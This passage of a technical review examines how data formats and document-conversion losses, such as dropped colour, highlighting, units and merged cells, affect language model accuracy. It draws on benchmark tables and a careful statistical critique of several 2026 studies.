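| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92 | 86 | 88 | 90 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 | 84 | 88 | 83 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 83 | 85 | 83 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78 | 78 | 76 | 76 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 | 79 | 75 | 74 | 5.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84 | 72 | 73 | 75 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73 | 80 | 79 | 70 | 10.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 82 | 71 | 77 | 71 | 11.1 |
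| Llama 4 Scout | 60 | 72 | 59 | 61 | 13.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58 | 71 | 51 | 63 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 49 | 45 | 48 | 9.8 |

The five models with an overall accuracy of at least 77 percent all had spreads below 5.5 points, and the other six had spreads of at least 9.8 points. This fits the argument that more capable models are less sensitive to formatting. But Claude Haiku 4.5 had a spread of 12.2 points and GPT-5-mini had a spread of 1.6, even though their overall accuracy differed by only one point, so capability alone does not explain the difference.

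The best format also varied by model. Markdown scored highest for Llama 4 Maverick, 8 points above the next format, and lowest for Claude Haiku 4.5. Opposite effects like these cancel out in an average over models, so the average is of little use to a developer who has already chosen a model and needs the results for that one.

### Why a non-significant result does not show equivalence

A p-value of 0.484 means the test did not detect a difference. To show that formats are equivalent, a researcher would first have to decide how large a difference would matter, say 2 points, and then show that the entire plausible range for the true difference is within 2 points of zero.

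This range can be estimated from the published figures. Eleven models answering 100 questions each makes 1,100 runs per format. If p is the accuracy and n the number of runs per format, the 95 percent margin on a difference between two formats is:

```
1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.74 × 0.26 / 1100) = 0.037
```

The margin of error is plus or minus 3.7 points, but the number of runs is uncertain. The reported chi-squared value of 2.45 fits about 575 runs per format, which would widen the margin to 5.1 points. The observed gap between YAML and JSON was 3.1 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from JSON being slightly better to YAML being 7 or 8 points better. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 3,700 runs per format.

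The calculation treats the runs as independent, although every format was tested on the same questions. Comparing formats question by question would probably narrow the margin, but McMillan does not report that comparison.

For a single model, with 100 runs per format, the margin of error is about 12 points. The 20-point gap for Llama 4 Maverick is hard to attribute to chance. The 12-point gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 is borderline, especially since it compares the best and worst of four scores, which would differ somewhat even if format had no effect. The small spreads of the strongest models are equally uncertain.

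### Unfamiliar formats and the cost of searching

Format had a clearer effect on token use. With file searches, the models used an average of 17,625 tokens with TOON, 38 percent more than the 12,729 they used with YAML, even though the TOON files were about 25 percent smaller. They used 16,320 with JSON and 20,382 with Markdown.

Markdown returned more text per search because its table rows are full of separators, and this overhead disappeared when the whole description was in the prompt. TOON packed more content into each line, so each match also returned more text. Models also tried search patterns from familiar formats, such as `CREATE TABLE` from SQL, before finding the right one for TOON. In the worst case, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 16 searches to answer a question that took 3 with YAML. McMillan calls the overhead a "grep tax".

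Haiku, the weaker of the two Claude models, needed more extra tokens for TOON as the database grew. It used 1.14 times as many tokens with TOON as with YAML at 10 tables, and 2.12 times as many at 1,000 tables. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio stayed at about 1.37. The models received no advice on searching TOON files, and a few examples in the prompt might have reduced the number of extra tokens.

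Format also influenced how models interpreted unclear questions. "Customer state" could mean the state in the customer's home address or the one recorded with the purchase. With Markdown, 72 percent of models chose one reading, but only 33 percent chose it with YAML. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the intended reading in every format. McMillan advises defining such terms before spending time on the choice of format. This is sensible for documents too, since a clear definition helps whichever format a user uploads.

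### Does robustness follow from mastering a task?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious version of the capability argument in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They argue that sensitivity depends mainly on the combination of model and task. In their view, once a model has mastered a task, it answers consistently however the question is put, so researchers need to spend less effort measuring robustness separately.

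In one study, researchers tested nine open models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, with tasks ranging from judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB) to answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Each example appeared in 24 configurations that combined two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three kinds of noise and two settings for randomness. A model counted as robust on an example if all 24 answers agreed. Across models and datasets, average accuracy explained 92.4 percent of the variance in robustness.

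High accuracy alone makes agreement likely, so the researchers compared their results with a random baseline. It assumes that each configuration has the same independent chance p of being correct, so the chance that all 24 are correct is p^24. This is 48 percent at 97 percent accuracy and below 1 percent at 80 percent accuracy. On IMDB, where the models were 95 to 97 percent accurate, the baseline predicted agreement on 33 to 54 percent of reviews, but actual agreement was 81 to 94 percent.

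This baseline is too easy to beat because it treats all questions as equally hard. A model that always classifies 95 of 100 reviews correctly and guesses on the other five would have an accuracy of about 97.5 percent. Its answers would agree on about 95 percent of reviews, far above the baseline of 54 percent, but the gap would show only that some reviews are easier than others. A baseline that gave each question its own difficulty would test the claim more fairly.

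The correlation still makes strong performance on a task a reasonable first sign of consistency. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) found a similar pattern across 132,000 prompt variations. Prompts with higher average performance also gave steadier results when their style changed.

There are clear exceptions, though. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed in accuracy by about one point, but the larger model was robust on 78 percent of questions and the smaller on 56 percent. Even on IMDB, one of the easiest tasks in the field, between 6 and 19 percent of reviews received more than one answer.

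Most of the 24 configurations have little to do with document format. The one closest to a formatting change replaced the spaces in a prompt with another character, such as a tab. The others reworded the prompt, added random text or changed the model's settings. The experiment did not include closed models.

More relevant evidence comes from ToRR, an earlier benchmark of reasoning over tables, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reanalysed. ToRR varied how it serialized the tables, and no format was consistently best. Its robustness score is 1 minus the average gap between a model's best and worst score on the same question. On questions about Wikipedia tables, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.92 with a robustness of 0.80, so even on a task it did well, its best and worst scores on the same question differed by 0.20 on average. On FinQA, which covers financial reports, Llama 3.1 8B was the most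 robust model, at 0.63, but also the least accurate, at 4 percent, because a model can be robust by being consistently wrong.

### Separating layout from typos and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges the claim that stronger models solve the problem. It tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models on altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. The changes were word-level noise, characters added around the prompt, added context such as a persona, and paraphrases. In checks on the riskiest word-level changes, about 99.8 percent of altered questions kept the information needed to answer them.

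For each group, the researchers took the change that lowered accuracy most and averaged the loss over the benchmarks. For word-level noise, the average loss was 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.3 for GPT-5, and 7.1 to 9.4 for the open models. The researchers conclude that frontier models are sensitive in much the same way as smaller ones.

But the groups combine changes that differ greatly in how much they matter for documents. The table splits up the groups and shows the loss of accuracy in points, with a minus sign for a gain.

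| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.28 | 9.32 | 7.54 | 7.49 | 9.32 |
| Random runs of extra spaces | 6.49 | 4.50 | 1.47 | 5.49 | 9.42 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.19 | 3.68 | 0.11 | −0.05 | 1.10 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 1.87 | 0.77 | 4.64 | 6.65 | 21.61 |
| Spaces at both ends | −1.46 | −0.83 | 5.41 | 3.16 | 3.56 |
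| Line breaks at both ends | −1.00 | 0.11 | 1.97 | −0.33 | 3.29 |
| Reworded sentence structure | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0.49 | 0.88 | −1.78 |

Adding characters at the ends of a prompt changes only its layout, and the frontier models handled this much better than most of the open models did. Typos and paraphrases change the wording, so results on them are weak evidence about the effect of switching from CSV to JSON.

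The capability argument does not easily explain the effect of extra spaces. They add no words, yet they caused Claude Opus 4.5's largest loss, more than four times that of Qwen3-32B. The spaces were scattered through the text in random runs of up to ten. This is messier than any standard document format, such as Markdown or HTML, and closer to the output of a poor converter.

Scoring may account for some of the open models' losses. The scoring program accepted an answer only if it was inside a specified tag. When prompts contained worked examples and had quotation marks at both ends, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7 percent, well below what guessing would achieve, so many of its outputs probably had no answer inside the tag. This failure matters for software that depends on the tag, but it is different from misreading the question.

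The comparison is also limited because Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its results may understate what it can do. They also ran each test only once, so they could not separate the effect of a change from ordinary variation between runs. In a further test on Claude Opus 4.5, asking the model to reason step by step only reduced the average loss from word-level changes from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

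Golsefid's study of mathematics problems makes it easier to separate the effects of formatting from those of wording, because its formatting changes left the wording alone. The table shows baseline accuracy, then accuracy under three kinds of change, weighted toward tests that altered the text more.

| Model | Unchanged | Formatting | Typos and other noise | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.965 |
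| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.943 | 0.946 | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.893 | 0.812 | 0.853 | 0.867 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.723 | 0.732 | 0.472 | 0.685 |

Formatting changes did not lower the scores of the two strongest models, and no model fell below 80 percent of its own baseline at any level of formatting disruption. This study's layout results therefore support the capability view. But sensitivity to formatting did not decline steadily as model strength increased. Phi-4-mini, the weakest model, was unaffected by formatting but badly affected by typos, while GPT-4o-mini lost eight points when the formatting changed. The problems were also only a few sentences long, so models had much less structure to recover than they would in a table with hundreds of cells.

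### Size, training and the remaining exceptions

"Stronger" can mean larger, better trained or more accurate on a given task, and the evidence differs for each. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity fell steadily with size within a series of models, but that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, were more sensitive than models that use all of it. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites older work that found the opposite effect of size in Meta's Llama-2 chat models. The standard deviation across prompts rose from 0.133 in the smallest version to 0.156 in the largest, even though average performance improved. The largest version still had a gap of 45 points between its best and worst prompts.

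Training seems to matter at least as much as size. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested models that had been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions and use tools. On 100 software repair tasks, MiMo-V2.5-Base solved 14.7 percent when it communicated with its tools in JSON, 30.7 percent in Markdown and 42.0 percent in a mixture of Markdown and XML, a tag-based format similar to HTML. Spreads this large are uncommon among finished models, which suggests that later training removes much of the sensitivity. That effect of training would also explain why a model can handle common formats well and struggle with rare ones.

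Strong models still have isolated weak spots. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on legal classification with a standard prompt that included worked examples. GPT-5.4 scored between 36 and 67 percent on five tasks where Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each exceeded 87 percent. On one task where it had scored poorly, a simpler prompt without examples raised its score to 92.9 percent. The two prompts differed in more than layout, so the gain can't be attributed to format alone. But anyone who tested only the first prompt would have concluded that the model could not do the task.

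Capability also gives less protection against changes to content, which are a different problem from changes to format. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), models with higher accuracy on unaltered scientific problems sometimes lost more accuracy when the problems contained faulty evidence or left out conditions.

### Tests on models from late 2026

The best test of the capability argument uses recent models and real table formats. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) reports one such test, run in October 2026. The models included the September version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from 2024, and Kev-27B, a version of Qwen3.8-27B that another developer had trained to return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers.

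One task was to decide whether a table supports a claim, and it used 2,000 claims from the TabFact benchmark. To check that each rewritten version had the same content, the researchers recovered the original request from it, including every cell and header. They also resent the original version, which separates cells with a # sign, to measure the rerun baseline. The table gives accuracy in percent.

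| Model | Markdown | CSV | JSON | HTML | Original | Original, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.7 | 77.1 | 75.7 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.3 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 80.5 | 81.2 | 80.7 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| Kev-27B | 89.6 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 |

Average accuracy varied by 1.2 points or less across the four common formats for three of the models. For GPT-6 Luna it varied by 3.1 points, slightly less than the 3.4-point change when the model received the original version again. Part of its loss with JSON came from the 7.3 percent of outputs that the scoring program could not use. These results strongly support the view that format has little effect on average accuracy for flat tables that reach the model intact.

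However, they don't show that the newer models are less sensitive. Only Kev-27B had a smaller spread than the 2024 model. Switching to one of the four formats changed 4.3 to 7.7 percent of Qwen3.8-27B's individual answers and 4.3 to 7.0 percent of Llama-3.3-70B's, while a rerun alone changed 0.7 percent for each. Kev-27B was more accurate and changed fewer answers, 2.9 to 4.7 percent, which fits the idea that models become more consistent as they master a task. GPT-6 Luna's results are harder to interpret because it ran with its reasoning switched off and with considerable randomness, and 13.5 percent of its answers changed on a rerun alone.

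The averages differed more on a second task, in which the models classified single rows of data, for example by predicting whether a person would donate blood again. The original version listed only the values and gave the field names, in order, in a separate description. The other versions placed each name next to its value or in a table header above it. Zhang, Ye and Zha scored this task with macro-F1, a version of F1 that gives every class equal weight.

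The bare list was the worst version for all three general-purpose models. All the versions held the same facts, but the bare list left the model to match each value to its name by counting positions. Switching to JSON raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 52.2 to 59.6 and GPT-6 Luna's from 62.5 to 66.5, while rerunning the original changed either model's score by less than a point. Llama-3.3-70B did best with full sentences, which raised its score from 44.0 to 48.5. Qwen3.8-27B, a model from 2026, therefore gained more than the 2024 Llama model.

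## The view that the harm comes from information lost in conversion

On this view, many apparent format effects are caused by content lost in conversion. If a converter drops the red colour that marks an urgent requirement, or separates a number from its row label, the model has to guess what the original said or answer as if nothing were missing. The loss is hard to notice because the conversion finishes without an error and the text looks complete.

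Missing content can't explain every format effect, because answers also changed in tests by Zhang, Ye and Zha, where every rewritten table was complete. It more plausibly explains the CSV failures that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found in commercial workflows, because nobody checked what text reached those models.

### Finding the requirements an author marked

The main evidence for this view comes from Zhao and colleagues at Amazon. They collected Word policy documents in which some requirements were marked with red text or highlighting, and asked a model to list every marked requirement. They took the correct answers from the formatting recorded in each file, so they did not have to judge which requirements mattered. They found 84 suitable documents, with 332 marked and 4,192 unmarked requirements, and used 76 of the documents in the main comparison.

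A program scored the answers by looking for four consecutive words from the start of each requirement. *Precision* is the share of listed requirements that the author had marked, and *recall* is the share of marked requirements that the model listed. F1 combines the two:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Claude Opus 4.6 answered questions using several versions of each document. Docling is a widely used converter that produces Markdown, while docx2python is an existing tool that keeps character formatting as HTML tags. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a model can't score well by listing everything. The recall figures below are calculated from the published F1 and precision.

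| Version given to the model | F1 | Precision | Recall | Unmarked requirements wrongly listed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' converter, marks labelled | 0.690 | 0.824 | 0.59 | 1.1 |
| Researchers' converter, marks unlabelled | 0.605 | 0.811 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| docx2python | 0.586 | 0.797 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| docling | 0.150 | 0.196 | 0.12 | 4.3 |
| Plain text | 0.075 | 0.437 | 0.04 | 0.5 |

The researchers built the converter that scored highest, but their main result doesn't depend on it. With docx2python, F1 was still almost four times as high as with docling and almost eight times as high as with plain text.

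The wording of a requirement only weakly indicates whether its author marked it. Zhao and colleagues trained a simple text classifier to tell marked requirements from unmarked ones, and it scored 0.664 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They call this a ceiling for any method that ignores formatting. A better classifier might score higher, though Claude did poorly without the marks.

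The rate of false positives was about four times as high with docling as with the researchers' converter. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model guessing when it can't see the marks. But plain text lacks the marks too, and the model made the fewest false positives with it. At these rates, all 84 documents would yield about 40 correct and 180 incorrect requirements with docling, compared with about 14 correct and 21 incorrect with plain text. Docling keeps some structure that plain text lacks, and the model may have mistaken it for emphasis, though the study did not test this. A compliance officer would miss nearly all the priorities with plain text, but would get a list of mostly wrong ones with docling.

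In a further test, a model first reorganised each document into a set of reference files, and the question was then answered from those files. The text of the marked requirements survived at similar rates with all three converters: 66.5 percent with the researchers' own, 63.4 percent with docx2python and 60.7 percent with docling. F1 was 0.503, 0.258 and 0.084 respectively. All three converters kept most of the words but lost the record of which ones the author had marked.

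### Which marks mattered

The researchers removed one kind of formatting at a time, leaving the words unchanged, to find out which kinds carried the information. Removing highlighting lowered the average F1 per document by 0.302, and removing colour lowered it by 0.262. Removing bold, italic, strikethrough or typewriter-style text changed it by no more than 0.003. As expected, removing colour lowered F1 from 0.699 to 0.214 on documents that used colour for their marks, but F1 stayed at 0.694 on those that used highlighting.

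Zhao and colleagues conclude that bold is too common to be informative, and note that one document has over a thousand bold passages. That may be true, but the experiment could hardly have shown otherwise, because the correct answers were all red or highlighted requirements and removing bold could not remove any of them. The result does show that bold text wasn't distracting the model.

Which formatting matters depends on the question. Strikethrough, for example, had no effect on this task, but someone who asks for the current fee needs to know that the author crossed out the old one.

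### Six models and the value of a label

The researchers repeated the test on six models, though they did not run docling on all of them. The table gives F1.

| Model | Marks labelled | Marks unlabelled | docx2python | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.687 | 0.605 | 0.586 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.629 | 0.531 | 0.499 | 0.048 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.615 | 0.577 | 0.544 | 0.007 |
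| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.534 | 0.468 | 0.510 | 0.045 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.358 | 0.346 | 0.263 | 0.068 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.164 | 0.173 | 0.180 | 0.018 |

No model did well with plain text, which supports the claim that a stronger model can't make up for information it never receives. But even when the marks were present, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 did worse than the older Claude models. Sonnet 5 was right about 96 percent of the requirements it listed but found only 9 percent of those the author had marked. It could do the task when the document named the priority requirements in words, since all six models had passed that control test. Its low score therefore can't be due to conversion loss alone, because a model can fail to use a mark that the converter preserved.

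Labels are meant to preserve information that conversion would otherwise lose. The researchers' converter marks red text with a tag such as `[COLOR:#FF0000]`, and can also label the paragraph as a critical warning. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, then compared labelled and unlabelled versions of 79 documents, six times each. Labels raised the average F1 per document by 0.085 (95 percent confidence interval 0.035 to 0.145).

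The evidence for this gain is fairly weak. Labels improved the score on 13 documents, lowered it on 4 and made no difference on 62, which gives a p-value of 0.049. If labels had lowered the score on one of those 13 instead, the p-value would have been 0.14. The gain was statistically significant for only three of the six models: Claude Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6.

The labels also follow almost the same rule as the correct answers. The converter labels red text as a critical warning and other highlighted text as a warning, and the scoring program treats red or highlighted requirements as the ones to find. This labelling suits documents that use colour to show priority, but it would mislead the model in a draft where yellow means "check this date with the legal team".

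### How often an answer depends on formatting

Colour is common in policy documents. Of the 6,462 that Zhao and colleagues scanned, 32.8 percent contained red text or highlighting, and 10.3 percent had it on a sentence that expressed an obligation. But these figures don't show how often the answer to a question depends on such a mark.

The task provides little evidence about ordinary questions, because the researchers built it so that the answer was in the formatting. The 84 suitable documents were 1.3 percent of those scanned, and the question was directly about the author's emphasis. Someone who asks how many days of leave a policy allows might get the right answer from plain text. The study shows that losing colour can be decisive, but it can't show how often that happens in everyday use. The researchers compared the file's marks with images of the pages, but human readers didn't check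 whether each red or highlighted sentence was a priority.

Microsoft's Office Comprehension Benchmark is broader, with questions that cover many features of a document. Zhao and colleagues used 326 questions about 59 Word files. The table gives average scores for some of the groups.

| Questions about | Number | Plain text | docling | docx2python | Researchers' converter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
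| Text | 59 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 1.000 |
| Tables | 143 | 0.916 | 0.939 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Fonts | 24 | 0.083 | 0.312 | 0.604 | 0.750 |
| Links | 16 | 0.062 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Comments | 11 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 1.000 |
| Footnotes | 8 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| All questions | 326 | 0.634 | 0.720 | 0.810 | 0.959 |

Plain text was enough for nearly all questions about a document's words and most questions about its tables. It failed on links, comments and footnotes, which are part of the document's content. Only 38 of the 326 questions depended on formatting. Microsoft chose the questions to test whether software preserves different parts of a file, so the mix of questions isn't evidence of what people usually ask.

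The lead of the researchers' converter is partly the result of repairs that this benchmark prompted, which raised its score from 0.853 to 0.959.

Tracked changes, Word's record of edits, can cause factual errors when a document is converted to plain text. Zhao and colleagues examined 28 revisions in which one value had replaced another. The conversion lost the value altogether in 16 cases and kept only the old one in 3. The sample is too small to estimate how often this leads to wrong answers, but when a model receives only the old value, nothing in its input shows that the value is out of date.

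PDFs also lose formatting, but for a different reason. A PDF has no field that marks text as highlighted, and a highlight is just a coloured rectangle drawn behind the letters. In 126 formatting checks, simple text extraction found the relevant words 107 times but recovered none of the formatting. The researchers' converter and pymupdf4llm, a tool that turns PDFs into Markdown, each recovered the formatting in 65 of the checks.

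### When a table keeps its numbers but loses their meaning

Conversion can damage a table even if it preserves every number. *Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) compared converters on the audited accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat, a 780-page PDF that is mostly tables.

The conversion tool markitdown separated row labels from their figures and broke 5,547 rows of data into 2,589 tables, about two rows each. The researchers judged this damage impossible to repair because nothing in the output shows which label belongs to which figure. Cloudconvert collapsed whole tables into single cells, with up to 30 printed rows in one cell. Docling ran out of memory on the researchers' computer, so they did not rate it. The researchers chose pymupdf4llm because it kept the columns aligned.

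All three converters that finished recovered about 15,940 distinct numbers with almost no garbled characters, so a check that only counted numbers would have passed them all. In the dosage table from the start of this report, the same damage would leave both 200 and 100 in the text, but readers could not tell which is the adult maximum.

This comparison covers a single document, and the researchers rated the output themselves, knowing which tool had produced it. It is good evidence that such failures occur but weak evidence about which converter is best in general.

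Even the chosen converter made serious errors. In a table of loans, it put the digits of an interest rate in one cell and the decimal point in the cell below, so 11.00 percent became 1100. Tamang and colleagues found some damage in 3.0 percent of the rows containing numbers, and an error in the size of a number in 0.09 percent, or 11 rows. These averages understate the risk for some questions, because nearly all the detached decimal points were in two of the financial statements. In an informal test, the researchers first blamed a system for a wrong answer about these loans, then found that it had located and read the right lines.

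Cutting the converted text into pieces can lose more information. The Gujarat accounts give some amounts in lakh (100,000 rupees) and others in crore (10 million rupees), and state the unit in a heading typically 13 lines above the figure. A model that receives the figure without the heading can be wrong by a factor of 100. When Tamang and colleagues cut the text into pieces of about 2,000 characters, 18.0 percent of the pieces with numbers in tables had no unit. With pieces of 800 characters, the share was 67.4 percent.

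Copying the nearest unit and year headings into each piece reduced the first figure to 0.3 percent. But 28.9 percent of the pieces still had no financial year, and changing the size of the pieces made little difference. So even when a converter reproduces a table correctly, the model can receive numbers without the information needed to interpret them.

### Grading errors by their consequences

Many older measures score a converter's output by its similarity to a reference text. On a long page, one wrong digit hardly lowers such a score, while a harmless difference in HTML tags can lower it noticeably. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading each error by how badly it could mislead a reader.

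The benchmark has 4,317 pages from 2,645 documents and covers text, formatting, tables, charts, forms and the position of items on the page. Errors that could mislead, such as a wrong amount or swapped column headers, are critical. Errors that leave a visible gap are major, and those that preserve the meaning are minor. Differences that preserve the information, such as extra HTML markup around a table, should carry no penalty. This roughly separates changes of format from losses of content.

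For every area except position, a page's score is the lower of two numbers:

```
page score = min(content score, 1 − total penalties for errors)
```

A converter therefore can't make up for a serious error by copying the rest of the page correctly. On one page, a Mistral converter invented a table of percentages. An older measure gave 98.6 out of 100 both to this output and to one without the invented table. The new measure gave 58.7 to the output with the table and 100 to the one without it.

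Doulcet and colleagues tested 44 configurations of specialist converters and of general models that transcribed page images. The table shows a selection. The first three columns are scores out of 100. The last is the average number of critical errors per page on the general collections, which exclude the sets of especially difficult pages.

| System | Overall | Tables with complex headers | Strikethrough | Critical errors per page |
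|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaParse (Agentic Plus) | 90.1 | 90.3 | 94.5 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 93.7 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 84.2 | 87.4 | 89.2 | 1.26 |
| Reducto | 83.9 | 70.2 | 32.6 | 1.36 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 74.3 | 72.0 | 87.1 | 0.78 |
| Mistral OCR 4.1 | 67.8 | 77.1 | 25.3 | 2.02 |

Even the best system made about two critical errors for every three pages. Serious conversion errors therefore remain common in tools from late 2026, although they may be concentrated on a few very bad pages. The overall score also does not show where a system is weak. Reducto came within two points of Claude Opus 5.5 overall but scored 61 points lower on strikethrough. On tables with complex headers, the specialist converters' scores ranged from 34.5 to 90.3.

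A converter can also have a low error count because it left something out. Mistral OCR 4.1 extracted almost no data from charts, and in another configuration that extracted some, its critical errors rose from 2.02 to 7.13 per page. Omitting a chart's data may be safer than getting it wrong, but it doesn't help someone who asks about the chart.

The grades depend on judgements about what readers need. Doulcet and colleagues class a lost strikethrough as critical and a lost highlight as minor, and they don't list lost font colour as an error. Yet in Zhao and colleagues' task, colour and highlighting carried nearly all the information that mattered. A converter could score well on this benchmark and still be a poor choice for a company that marks its priorities in red. Users can change the penalties, but they can't penalise lost font colour unless the software is able to detect it.

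The researchers work for LlamaIndex, which makes LlamaParse, the top-ranked system. They publish the list of errors and their severity, so others can inspect the choices behind the ranking. They also refined their measures on the same test cases they used to show that the measures follow the severity rules, so the agreement is probably higher than it would be on new cases.

ParseBench-2 scores the converted page, not the answers a model gives from it. A single lost minus sign can reverse the answer to an important question, but a wrong value does no harm if nobody asks about its row. Doulcet and colleagues leave the effect on later uses of the text to future work, so the number of critical errors per page can't yet be translated into a rate of wrong answers.

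## Comparing Markdown, HTML, CSV, JSON, LaTeX and page images

Every table has to be written in some syntax, even when the conversion loses nothing. The choice of syntax made little difference to average accuracy on flat tables in tests by Zhang, Ye and Zha, and McMillan found no reliable difference between formats for database descriptions. Tables with merged cells and grouped headers are a harder test because some formats cannot represent those features.

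*TeleTables* describes *Table Meets LLM* (Sui and colleagues, 2024) as one of the first systematic analyses of how language models understand tables. Kim and colleagues cite *Table Meets LLM* as evidence that results depend on how a table is serialized, which separators it uses and the order of its contents. They argue that later comparisons lacked a way to describe what structure each format preserves, and they propose one.

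### What each syntax can state

Kim and colleagues divide table structure into six features. The table shows which formats can express each feature. Their comparison does not include JSON.

| Feature | Meaning | CSV | Markdown | HTML | LaTeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Cells lie where rows and columns cross | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Headers | Some cells count as labels | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
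| Merged cells | One cell covers several rows or columns | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nested headers | One label groups other labels | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stacked sections | Several blocks share the same columns | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Combined tables | Tables with different columns form one unit | No | No | Partly | Yes |

The features define six levels of complexity, each adding one feature to the previous level. The dosage table has merged cells and nested headers, so it belongs to level 4.

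Markdown and CSV have no syntax for a cell that spans multiple columns, so an author has to leave the extra cells blank or repeat the label in them.

LTEM, the extended Markdown that Kim and colleagues propose, adds the missing symbols. The marker `<<` extends the cell on its left, `^^` extends the cell above, and every row above the dashes counts as a header. In LTEM the dosage table looks like this:

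```
| Patient | Tablet (mg) | << | Syrup (ml) | << |
| ^^ | Start | Max | Start | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 50 | 200 | 10 | 40 |
| Child | 25 | 100 | 5 | 20 |
```

This contains all the information in the HTML version, with far less markup. If merged cells are a serious obstacle, models should do clearly better on tables that contain them when the input is LTEM or HTML rather than Markdown or CSV.

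### Six formats on synthetic and real tables

To test this, Kim and colleagues generated 1,089 tables spread over the six levels, with four questions for each. A program set the layout of each table, Claude models filled in the contents, and GPT-5-mini wrote questions that required a lookup, a count, a comparison or a calculation. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 then answered every question with the table presented in six formats, three times each. The sixth format was MultiMarkdown, an existing Markdown extension that can merge cells across columns.

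The researchers repeated the test on 515 real tables from HiTab, a public benchmark of nested-header tables from Wikipedia and statistical reports. The table gives average accuracy in percent under the study's two scoring rules, one comparing wording and the other comparing only numbers.

| Format | Synthetic, wording | Synthetic, numbers | HiTab, wording | HiTab, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTEM | 81.3 | 94.3 | 28.9 | 50.4 |
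| HTML | 81.2 | 94.5 | 29.5 | 51.9 |
| Markdown | 81.0 | 94.5 | 28.5 | 51.5 |
| MultiMarkdown | 81.0 | 94.6 | 28.1 | 52.0 |
| CSV | 80.8 | 94.0 | 26.6 | 51.5 |
| LaTeX | 77.7 | 93.3 | 29.2 | 52.7 |

On the synthetic tables, five of the six formats scored within half a point of each other. LaTeX scored 3.6 points below LTEM, and Qwen3-235B accounts for about 84 percent of that gap. That model lost about 15 points with LaTeX, while the other four lost between 0.2 and 1.1 points. These per-model figures are calculated from the paper's counts of cases in which a model was right with one of the two formats and wrong with the other.

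Unusable output explains part of the gap between LaTeX and HTML. The reported rate of responses that the scoring program could not interpret was 2.67 percent for LaTeX and 0.15 percent or less for every other format. If this rate is a share of all responses, it explains about 70 percent of the gap. But a note in the paper could also mean that it is a share of wrong responses only, in which case it explains about a sixth.

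On HiTab, LaTeX rose from last place to second under the wording rule and to first under the number rule. CSV came last under the wording rule, 2.9 points behind HTML, but matched Markdown under the number rule. Because the ranking changes with the dataset and the scoring rule, it gives little reason to prefer one format in general. The LaTeX result is more useful as a reason to check how a particular model handles a format.

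### Why Markdown lost so little

Markdown has no way to mark merged cells, yet it scored only 0.2 points below HTML on tables designed to contain many of them. Markdown scored 0.2 to 0.3 points below LTEM on the two levels without merged cells, and 0.2 to 0.5 points below it on the four levels that add them. On the 593 tables that actually contained merged cells, the scores were 78.3 and 78.7 percent. All formats did worse when merged cells and nested headers first appeared, so these tables were harder, but they were about equally hard in a format that can mark merged cells and one that can't.

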